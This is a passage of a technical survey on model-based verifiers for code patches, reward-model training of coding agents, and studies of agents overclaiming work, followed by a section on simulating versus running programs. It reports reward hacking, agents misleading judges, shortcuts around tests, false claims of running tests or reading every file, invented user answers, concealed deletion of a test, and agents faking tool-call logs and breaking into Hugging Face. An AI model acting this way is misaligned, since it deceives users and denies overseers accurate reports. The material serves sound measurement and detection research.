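The program stores every entry permanently and shows the model what is still missing. Anyone who later reruns the rules on the same entries will get the same decision. But the rules can't check whether the cited line supports the claim. In the Django case, a model could have cited the line in patch 1 that calls `format`, predicted a pass, and satisfied that part of the check.

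| Claude Opus 4.8, correct verdicts (%) | SWE-bench-Live | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Ugare and Chandra's template | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| AGINT | 70.8 | 71.0 |

The template was right about 69% of the time with a newer model, compared with 93% in the original study. The missing reference patch, the newer code and the choice of difficult cases could all have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The template's advantage over free reasoning also disappeared on SWE-bench-Live.

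Most errors were bad patches that got through. The published scores imply that on SWE-bench-Live, Opus 4.8 with the template accepted 60 of the 64 good patches but failed to reject 36 of the 64 bad ones. At those rates, if 20% of patches were good, 29% of the accepted ones would be good.

AGINT's rules helped weaker models more. GLM-5, an open model, improved from 54.7% with free reasoning to 63.0% with the rules on SWE-bench-Live, mainly because it rejected more bad patches. On DeepSWE it reached only 50.7% with the rules, no better than guessing. For Opus 4.8, He and colleagues claim no improvement, where the differences were small and they had run the two rival methods only once.

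They also tested a version of AGINT that could run code. It had to confirm suspected bugs in Java programs by writing an input that triggered them, and it could report success only if the program around the model reproduced the crash. On 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, it confirmed all the faults and raised no false alarms. The model had submitted supposed crashes for 138 of the 142 repaired programs, but none of them occurred when the programs were run.

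### Training agents on a verifier's verdicts

Developers of coding agents need to judge huge numbers of code changes. In reinforcement learning, every attempt at a task needs a reward, which normally comes from running the tests. Zeng and colleagues' system, Dockerless, replaces that run with a verifier based on a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

The verifier receives the bug report, the reference patch and the new patch. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. A separate agent searches the repository to answer each question. The verifier reads the answers and outputs 1 for a correct patch or 0 for an incorrect one. The probability it assigns to 1 serves as a score.

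Zeng and colleagues measure the quality of these scores by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good patch scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so random scores would give 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose three good patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The good patch scores higher in five of the six possible good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83.

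Dockerless reached an AUC of 81.0 on patches for SWE-bench Verified and 72.1 on a set covering several programming languages. The best general-purpose models, given the same patches without access to the repository, reached 75.9 and 63.9. Searching the repository explains only part of the lead, because the trained verifier scored 78.3 on the first set without searching.

In one case, a patch for the plotting library Matplotlib solved the problem but looked quite different from the reference patch. An earlier trained verifier, which couldn't search the repository, gave it a score of 0.035. Dockerless found that the patch correctly covered both axes of the plot and gave it 0.996.

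The researchers then used the verdicts to train an agent in two stages. They first fine-tuned a second copy of the Qwen model on the 4,000 of 16,000 attempts that Dockerless had scored highest, then trained it with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they repeated the second stage with real tests as the reward. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved, according to real tests.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Multilingual (%) | Pro (%) |
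|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Then trained on Dockerless verdicts | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Then trained on real test results | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two final agents differ by only two tasks out of 500. But reinforcement learning added only 1.8 points with real tests as the reward and 1.4 with the verdicts, so the result shows mainly that the verdicts were a good substitute for real tests in a short training run with small gains.

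Dockerless also depended on earlier real runs. A larger model wrote the example judgments used to train the verifier, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those that agreed with actual test results, covering about 3,700 bug reports. The verifier also needs a reference patch for every task, so it can extend training to repositories that nobody can run, but only if someone has already fixed the bug.

Judging a change without running it saves the work of building environments, but it doesn't save time once they exist. A verdict took about 180 seconds per attempt, and running the tests took no longer. Both were short compared with the agent's own work, which averaged 38 minutes.

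### Agents without a working environment

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much worse agents do when they can't run a project. They gave four large models the same tasks with and without the project's environment. Without it, the agents could still run ordinary commands on a plain Linux system with a copy of the code. Their success rates fell by 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points, with an average drop of 7.1. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, lost only 3 to 4 points. The agents could evidently fix most of these bugs by reading the code.

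The agent trained on Dockerless verdicts, without environments, still needed an environment to do its best work. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 62.0% to 53.8% when it had to work without one. In the fine-tuning stage, examples from working environments gave better results, by 7.0 points for Rust and 13.3 points for C. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because compilers report many mistakes in these languages, but they caution that two languages are limited evidence.

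In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate the missing environment with two models. One predicts what a command would print, and the other predicts the final test report. Ordinary software still reads and edits files, because a model might invent them. Fine-tuning in this setting raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. Both simulators were trained on records of real environments and, unlike the agent, were given the reference patch.

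### When a good selector is a bad teacher

SWE-RM, an earlier verifier with 30 billion parameters, scores an agent's attempt from its full record, without searching the repository. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) report that choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised one Qwen agent's success rate from 67.0% to 74.6%.

The team found that a verifier can be good at choosing among an agent's attempts and still be useless for training. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing, improving the agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When each supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, one agent improved steadily and the other's training collapsed.

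A verifier only has to rank a good attempt first when choosing among several, but in training every score counts. The verifier that failed was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its calibration was about three times worse. A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct.

SWE-RM's scores were more useful for training as an addition to real tests than as a replacement for them. An agent rewarded on real tests alone reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and one rewarded on both tests and scores reached 54.8%. An agent rewarded on the scores alone learned faster at first but ended up weaker, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores.

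### Does training teach a model to persuade its verifier?

He and colleagues consider false acceptances the more dangerous error in training, because a bad patch that the verifier accepts earns as much reward as a working one, and the agent can repeat the trick. Rejecting a good patch only wastes one attempt.

Models that judge code respond to features unrelated to whether the code works. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) identifies several, including comments that say the code is correct or that an expert wrote it. An agent could learn to write such comments without planning to deceive, because training would make them more common if they happened to raise its scores.

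The clearest evidence that agents can learn to exploit a model acting as judge comes from web pages. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents rewarded by a model that read their code and looked at screenshots. The agents learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. When the judge instead saw recordings of a browser clicking through the finished page, code length stayed stable and the agents did better on separate test tasks. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained on search tasks also learned to mislead a model-based verifier, until the researchers added another check.

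There is less evidence about patches to large codebases. Ugare and Chandra suggest using their verifier to provide rewards but didn't train an agent with it. Zeng and colleagues did train an agent with their verifier, and it improved on real tests, so it can't have learned mainly to fool the verifier. But they trained it for only 50 steps, and an agent can take time to learn to exploit its reward. In one of the Qwen Team's experiments, with real tests as the reward, the agent's honest success rate dropped sharply only late in training.

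That experiment also shows that real tests don't prevent cheating. The agent learned shortcuts around the task, such as finding the original fix online. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests using shortcuts. When the team added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalized suspicious behavior, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share that passed without shortcuts rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitor to classify attempts as honest, so a passing attempt that used a trick the monitor missed would have counted as honest.

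## Do models report runs and checks that never took place?

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report, which may be all that the person who assigned the task reads. If the report ends with "All 16 tests pass," the agent may have run the tests and read the output, only simulated them in its reasoning, or done neither. The sentence looks the same in each case and may be true in all of them, because code can be correct even if nobody has run it.

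In an early account, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organization Transluce describe OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claiming to have run code that it had no way of running. Models can misreport simulated runs too. Halstead and Westover gave the smaller o3-mini a program, asked for its result and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They present its response as an example of a model claiming to have completed a task it could not do.

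### Predictions, observations and inventions

Suppose an agent has edited a function and run nothing. It could report on the tests in several ways:

| Report | What it is |
|---|---|
| "I haven't run the tests, but I expect all 16 to pass." | An honest prediction |
| "All 16 tests pass." | A prediction worded as an observation |
| "I ran the test suite, and all 16 tests passed in 0.4 seconds." | A false claim about work done |

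If a model says "the tests pass" without running them, and they would in fact pass, the statement is true, but a claim to have run them is still false. The statement alone also misleads, because readers will take it to mean that a computer ran the tests. Even the best models sometimes get a simulated run wrong, and those readers won't allow for that risk.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, turned this distinction into written rules for a study at Transluce. A model applied the rules to records of real coding sessions to find agents that oversold their work. An agent may estimate that a change "should be roughly 60% faster", but it oversells if it later repeats the estimate as a measurement. A caveat counts only if it names what is missing, so an agent that never ran the test suite can't make up for it by inviting the user to get in touch about any problems.

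In one example from Transluce's rules, an agent reported a prediction as an observation. A user complained that a link was missing from a website's menu. The agent found that the code for the link had never gone live, so it deployed the code and requested the page. The site redirected it to the login screen, so it never saw the menu, but it still listed the link under "Verified working". It had some reason to expect the link to be there, because it had written the code and the deployment had succeeded.

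In another example, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. For each one, the agent made up a specific choice and recorded it as the user's. It saved these as a file of product decisions, and the user asked why nobody had asked them anything.

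### Claims to have read every file

The most systematic measurement concerns claims about reading files, not running code. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. The tasks are to plan a software team's coming weeks of work from its backlog, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security flaws, review a computer system's configuration, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The agent should read every file in each task. The files fit in each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

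The researchers ran 12 models, most of them 20 times on each task. Software then checked the record of each run to see which files' contents had reached the agent. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. A judge model compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had read. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The agent therefore misled the user in about four out of five incomplete runs. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it didn't mention the gap in about two thirds of its incomplete runs.

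Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. The false claim didn't cause the extra misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check.

These rates don't show how often agents invent test runs. Reading dozens of files is long and tedious, while running a test suite may take one command, so an agent has less to gain by skipping it. The researchers also made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models.

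### False reports in ordinary work

Estimates from less artificial settings vary enormously. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. Zhang used sessions from the same collection and added Transluce's own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives figures from the model's training. (A system card is a company's safety report on a model.)

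| Source | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any claim that the records contradict or don't support | 37.2% of 435 reports |
| Transluce, public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce, own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |
| Anthropic | Clear contradictions between the final report and the work | 0.18% of episodes on a shared set of training tasks |

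Much of the variation in rates comes from differences in what each team counted. Yang and colleagues included small errors, such as an agent reporting 14 items on a to-do list when there were ten. Zhang counted a case as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. In one case, the agent announced that it had converted a project's integration tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but left it out of its summary. Transluce's overall rate of about 2% covers only the public sessions, and including its own sessions lowers the rate to about 1%.

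Yang and colleagues also sorted by type 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 3.8% misreported what the agent had done, and 6.2% misreported the result of a check. In 69.3%, the agent overstated what it had achieved, often after real edits and tests. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

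Models therefore seem to exaggerate what a real run showed much more often than they invent a run. But the 339 claims include only those somebody noticed. An invented "all tests pass" is easy to overlook if the code happens to work, so the true share of invented runs could be higher.

The laboratories' figures suggest that newer models make fewer false claims. In Anthropic's comparison on shared tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed subtler ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, Coding Deception, for false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification and ongoing work. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models were given a task that needed a web search but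 had no working search tool. Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out its standard instructions against it, so the results can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate how often either misleads users. Both companies also count invented test runs together with other false statements, so the rate for invented runs alone is unknown.

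### Why models make false claims

One possible cause is imitation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and programmers usually write "all tests pass" after running the tests. A model that continues a report in the most likely way could write the same sentence without running anything. The agent with the sixteen unanswered questions fits this explanation, since it answered each one as a user might have. But the explanation is hard to test from finished reports alone, and it doesn't account for the large differences between models that presumably learned from much the same text.

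More evidence suggests that training rewards models for seeming to have finished. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case involving Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would output. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions of runs that never took place, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

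Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could go wrong. A grader that sees only the report may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing description of it. Or the training tasks may be so easy that models always do the work they report, leaving no false claims to penalize. A grader that reads the tool log could fix the first problem, but only longer or harder tasks would fix the second. They didn't test whether either problem causes overclaiming.

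OpenAI tried to correct o3's behavior by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Models that learn to admit when a task is impossible may not also learn to admit when they have left a possible task unfinished.

A third explanation is that the agent no longer has the information it needs when it writes the report. This can happen when it hands part of the work to subagents, helper agents that return only a summary. Smyth and colleagues compared 600 runs in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they couldn't. Subagents helped the agents cover more files, but of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% misled the user, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without.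 Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

Lost information can't fully explain the misleading reports, because agents working alone also misled users in most of their incomplete reviews. Some models record the truth in their reasoning and then report something else, as with the deleted test. When the reasoning doesn't admit the truth, the agent may have made an honest mistake, but a reader can't be sure, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

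### Checking whether a run took place

The tool log, which records each command an agent ran and its output, usually shows whether a run took place. If the log contains no command that runs the tests, "all tests pass" is at best a prediction. If it does contain one, the reader should check that the agent ran it after the last edit and on the right version of the code. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version, and the new one hadn't started yet.

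The log is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents expected the scoring system to read their records and tested ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records clearly contained faked tool calls.

A summary can hide what a run established, but the raw output shows it. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, but kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". The line meant only that the tool had finished without changing anything, and a later check found a formatting error. In one of Transluce's examples of accurate reporting,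 the output was "256 passed, 8 deselected in 5.52s", and the agent mentioned both the 256 tests that had passed and the eight that hadn't run.

Models can do some of the slow work of reading logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common types of false claim. Given the report and the record of the work, it found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught 59.7% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. These results depend on the team's own labels, which leave room for disagreement. For instance, the detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim, since that kind of installation normally creates the file.

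Rerunning the tests on a separate machine shows whether the code passes now, even if the agent invented its result or tampered with the log. A pass doesn't show that the agent ran the tests itself, so someone deciding whether to trust its next report still needs the log. The second machine should start from a fresh copy of the submitted code, because a test that passes on the agent's machine may depend on a file the agent didn't submit.

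## When is it worth simulating a program instead of running it?

It is rarely worth having a model simulate a program that a computer can run straight away. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a model writes a program and then either works out the result itself or has a Python interpreter run the program.

### The same kind of program, run or simulated

In 2022, two teams had models write their reasoning as a program, so that a computer could do the calculating. One of the examples that Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, put in their prompts is about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. In simplified form, the program is:

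```
budget = 23
price = 3
spent = 5 * price
left = budget - spent
```

The program contains only the numbers from the question. The interpreter works out that Olivia spends $15 and has $8 left.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 19.7% when it answered directly, 65.6% with ordinary chain of thought, and 72.0% when it wrote a program and an interpreter ran it. Gao and colleagues then removed the interpreter and had the model write the program and give the answer itself. Its score fell to 23.2%, so writing the reasoning as code helped little without a real run.

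That test put the model at a disadvantage, because the examples in the prompt went straight from the program to the answer, without the intermediate result of 15 that ordinary chain of thought would have included. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by also letting the model work through its program step by step. It used GSM8K and a harder version that replaces one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

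| How GPT-4o mini reached the answer | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| Program, then direct answer | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Program, then simulated step by step | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| Program, then real run | 90.5 | 70.4 |

The simulated run did as well as the real one with small numbers but trailed it by 19 points with large numbers, and by 18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote its programs separately for each method, so small differences may come from the programs themselves. Real runs also scored 20 points lower on the harder set, which arithmetic mistakes can't explain. Perhaps some questions stopped making sense when a random number replaced the original.

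Sprague and colleagues also reviewed 110 papers that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but less than one point on everything else. They conclude that it mainly helps models carry out exact steps, and that software made for those steps does them better.

But the software needs a valid program. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, GPT-4o mini translated each problem into formal logic for an automatic solver. The solver couldn't process a quarter of the translations. Even with random guesses for those problems, the method scored 62.6%, compared with 70.4% for chain of thought.

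### What later models changed

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other method from 2022, in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter runs it. Running the programs gave code-davinci-002 an 8.8-point lead over chain of thought on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and a 24-point lead on FinQA, which asks about company finances and involves numbers in the millions. With GPT-4, these leads shrank to 0.4 and 16 points, but the lead on a set of algebra questions grew from 9 points to 12.

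None of these experiments included reasoning models, which have since become far more accurate at single steps. To show why models shouldn't do long calculations, Chen and colleagues assumed that a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, so it would get 50 in a row right less than 1% of the time. GPT-5's results on long sums correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step, which would raise that figure to 99.5%. Interpreters therefore add little on school problems now, though they still matter for longer calculations. Program-aided prompting has also become ordinary tool use, since a coding agent can write and run a short script whenever a task requires a calculation.

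### Lines that no interpreter can run

Some steps are easy to name in a program but nearly impossible to write as code. One example is a function that decides whether a sentence is sarcastic. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, let the model call such a function without defining it. Python executes every line it can. When a line causes an error, the surrounding software gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the values of the variables, and the model predicts the new values. Here is an invented program of this kind:

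```
1  count = 0
2  for s in ["Oh great, more rain.", "The bus is late."]:
3      sarcastic = is_sarcastic(s)
4      if sarcastic:
5          count += 1
6  answer = count
```

| Line | Who works it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python | count = 0 |
| 2 | Python | s = "Oh great, more rain." |
| 3 | The model | sarcastic = True |
| 4–5 | Python | count = 1 |
| 2 | Python | s = "The bus is late." |
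| 3 | The model | sarcastic = False |
| 4 | Python | no change |
| 6 | Python | answer = 1 |

Python keeps count while the model identifies sarcasm. The researchers tested the method with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that mix language, logic and arithmetic.

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 72 |
| Program run by Python alone | 48 |
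| Program simulated by the model, answer only | 57 |
| Program simulated by the model, with a trace | 63 |
| Python for the whole program, or the model's trace if that fails | 82 |
| Python and the model, line by line | 84 |

The model did worse when it simulated the whole program itself than when it reasoned in ordinary language. Switching between Python and the model line by line scored only 2 points higher than the simpler method of trying Python first and having the model simulate the entire program if that fails. Most of the benefit came from using Python whenever it worked.

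If a model predicts the result of `sorted(numbers)`, a real run can show that it is wrong, as with the simulated runs discussed so far. In this example, there is no real run of `is_sarcastic` to check against, so the model's judgment is the only result available. A programmer can now get the same effect by writing an `is_sarcastic` function that sends the sentence to a language model, then running the whole program normally.

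### The cost of tracing a loop

Simulation can also be far slower than a real run. Take this loop, which squares a number, adds the loop counter and keeps the last three digits:

```
x = 1
for i in range(10000):
    x = (x * x + i) % 1000
```

Each round executes two lines, so a full trace has about 20,000 rows. Suppose a row takes ten tokens and the model writes 100 tokens per second. Suppose also that Python takes a tenth of a second to start and executes ten million simple lines per second. These are round figures, not measurements.

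| | Real run | Simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | 20,000 lines | 200,000 tokens |
| Time | about 0.1 seconds | about 33 minutes |

The real run is about 20,000 times faster, and nearly all of its time is spent starting Python. If the model wrote ten times faster and used half as many tokens per row, the real run would still be about 1,000 times faster. The model's trace would also probably be wrong. A model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has about a 14% chance of getting all 20,000 right. Even models trained on traces may not have been trained on any this long, since *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* left out traces with more than 10,000 events.

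Most slow programs are slow because they execute many steps, which usually makes them the worst ones to trace. Programs that spend their time waiting are an exception. The line `time.sleep(3600)` delays a real run by an hour but takes up only one row in a trace.

### When running the program is the hard part

A simulated run makes more sense when the program is short but hard to run. Under the same assumptions, a model could trace 20 steps of a function in about two seconds, while building the environment for a large codebase can take much longer. In *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues test simulated runs on 1,160 problems, including programs that depend on their environment and compute-heavy scientific programs.

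Simulation can also help when code is incomplete. If a program calls `tax_rate(country)` and nobody has written that function yet, a real run stops there, but a model can assume a rate of 20% and work through the rest. A programmer can also write a one-line stand-in that returns 0.2 and run everything else for real, which is usually better if the rest of the program is long or involves a lot of arithmetic.

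Simulating a dangerous program can't delete files or send e-mails, but a wrong prediction could still do harm if it persuaded somebody that the program was safe to run. A sandbox makes a real run less risky, though it may lack the data or outside services the program needs. Methods that rely on real runs also risk executing harmful code. Li and colleagues point out that their system executes whatever code the model writes as if it were harmless, and would need extra safeguards in ordinary use.

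### Predicting experiments that take hours

Machine-learning experiments are hard to replace with a trace because training a model takes an enormous number of steps, but an experienced researcher can often guess which of two methods will work better. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same, using tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering on which a single run can take up to nine hours.

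The team collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks, and formed 18,438 pairs of programs for the same task. The model received the task, both programs and a report on the data, and had to predict which program would score higher on the final test.

| Method | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0 |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 61.5 |
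| Real run, scored on separate validation data | 72.2 |

Even running the programs often led to the wrong choice, because a program that does well on validation data may do worse on the final test. DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved about half of the real run's advantage over guessing, and took seconds.

Those seconds don't include the time spent preparing the data report, which required a short real run. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to summarize the data, a person checked the script's output, and GPT-5.1 then described the findings in words. For example, the report might include a warning that only 8.5% of the cases were positive, so a program could look accurate while missing most of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 56.7% of the time with only the task and the programs, and 61.3% with the full report.

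Choosing among more programs was harder. With five candidates, the model put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. That is too unreliable for a final decision, but it can help an agent decide what to run next. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten candidates, uses predictions to choose one, and runs only that one. If each run took nine hours, this would cut the total running time from 90 hours to nine.

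In tests on five scientific tasks, the agent reached its best results in a sixth of the time it took a similar agent without predictions. It also beat 6% more of the human competitors on average. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three attempts at each task.

Other work from 2026 also supports caution. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), earlier studies found that models chose the better solution more often than chance but were far from perfect. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts everything a machine-learning program would print, including error messages and scores. A predicted error message can show an agent what to fix, unlike a prediction that one program is better than another. The system actually runs the program when its confidence in the prediction is too low.

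### Leaving the choice to the agent

An agent could also decide for itself when to simulate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this with games, navigation and robot tasks instead of programming. Before each action, the agent could simulate it in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions were accurate, unlike those of a language model tracing code.

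Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and lost the most, falling from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of the tasks and rose from 47% to 48%, and GPT-5 mini rose from 41% to 43%. Results got even worse when the researchers required agents to simulate every action before taking it.

Agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Those that used the simulator more tended to fail more, though this may be partly because they used it more on harder tasks. Many also used it to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options. Qian and colleagues suggest rewarding agents in training for useful simulations and penalizing repeated ones.

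The programming methods that benefited from simulation left fewer of these decisions to the model. In Zheng and colleagues' agent, a fixed procedure determined when to predict and which candidate to run. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, a fixed rule chose among programs after the simulated tests. The repair loop left the decision to the model, but the researchers had trained the model for that loop.
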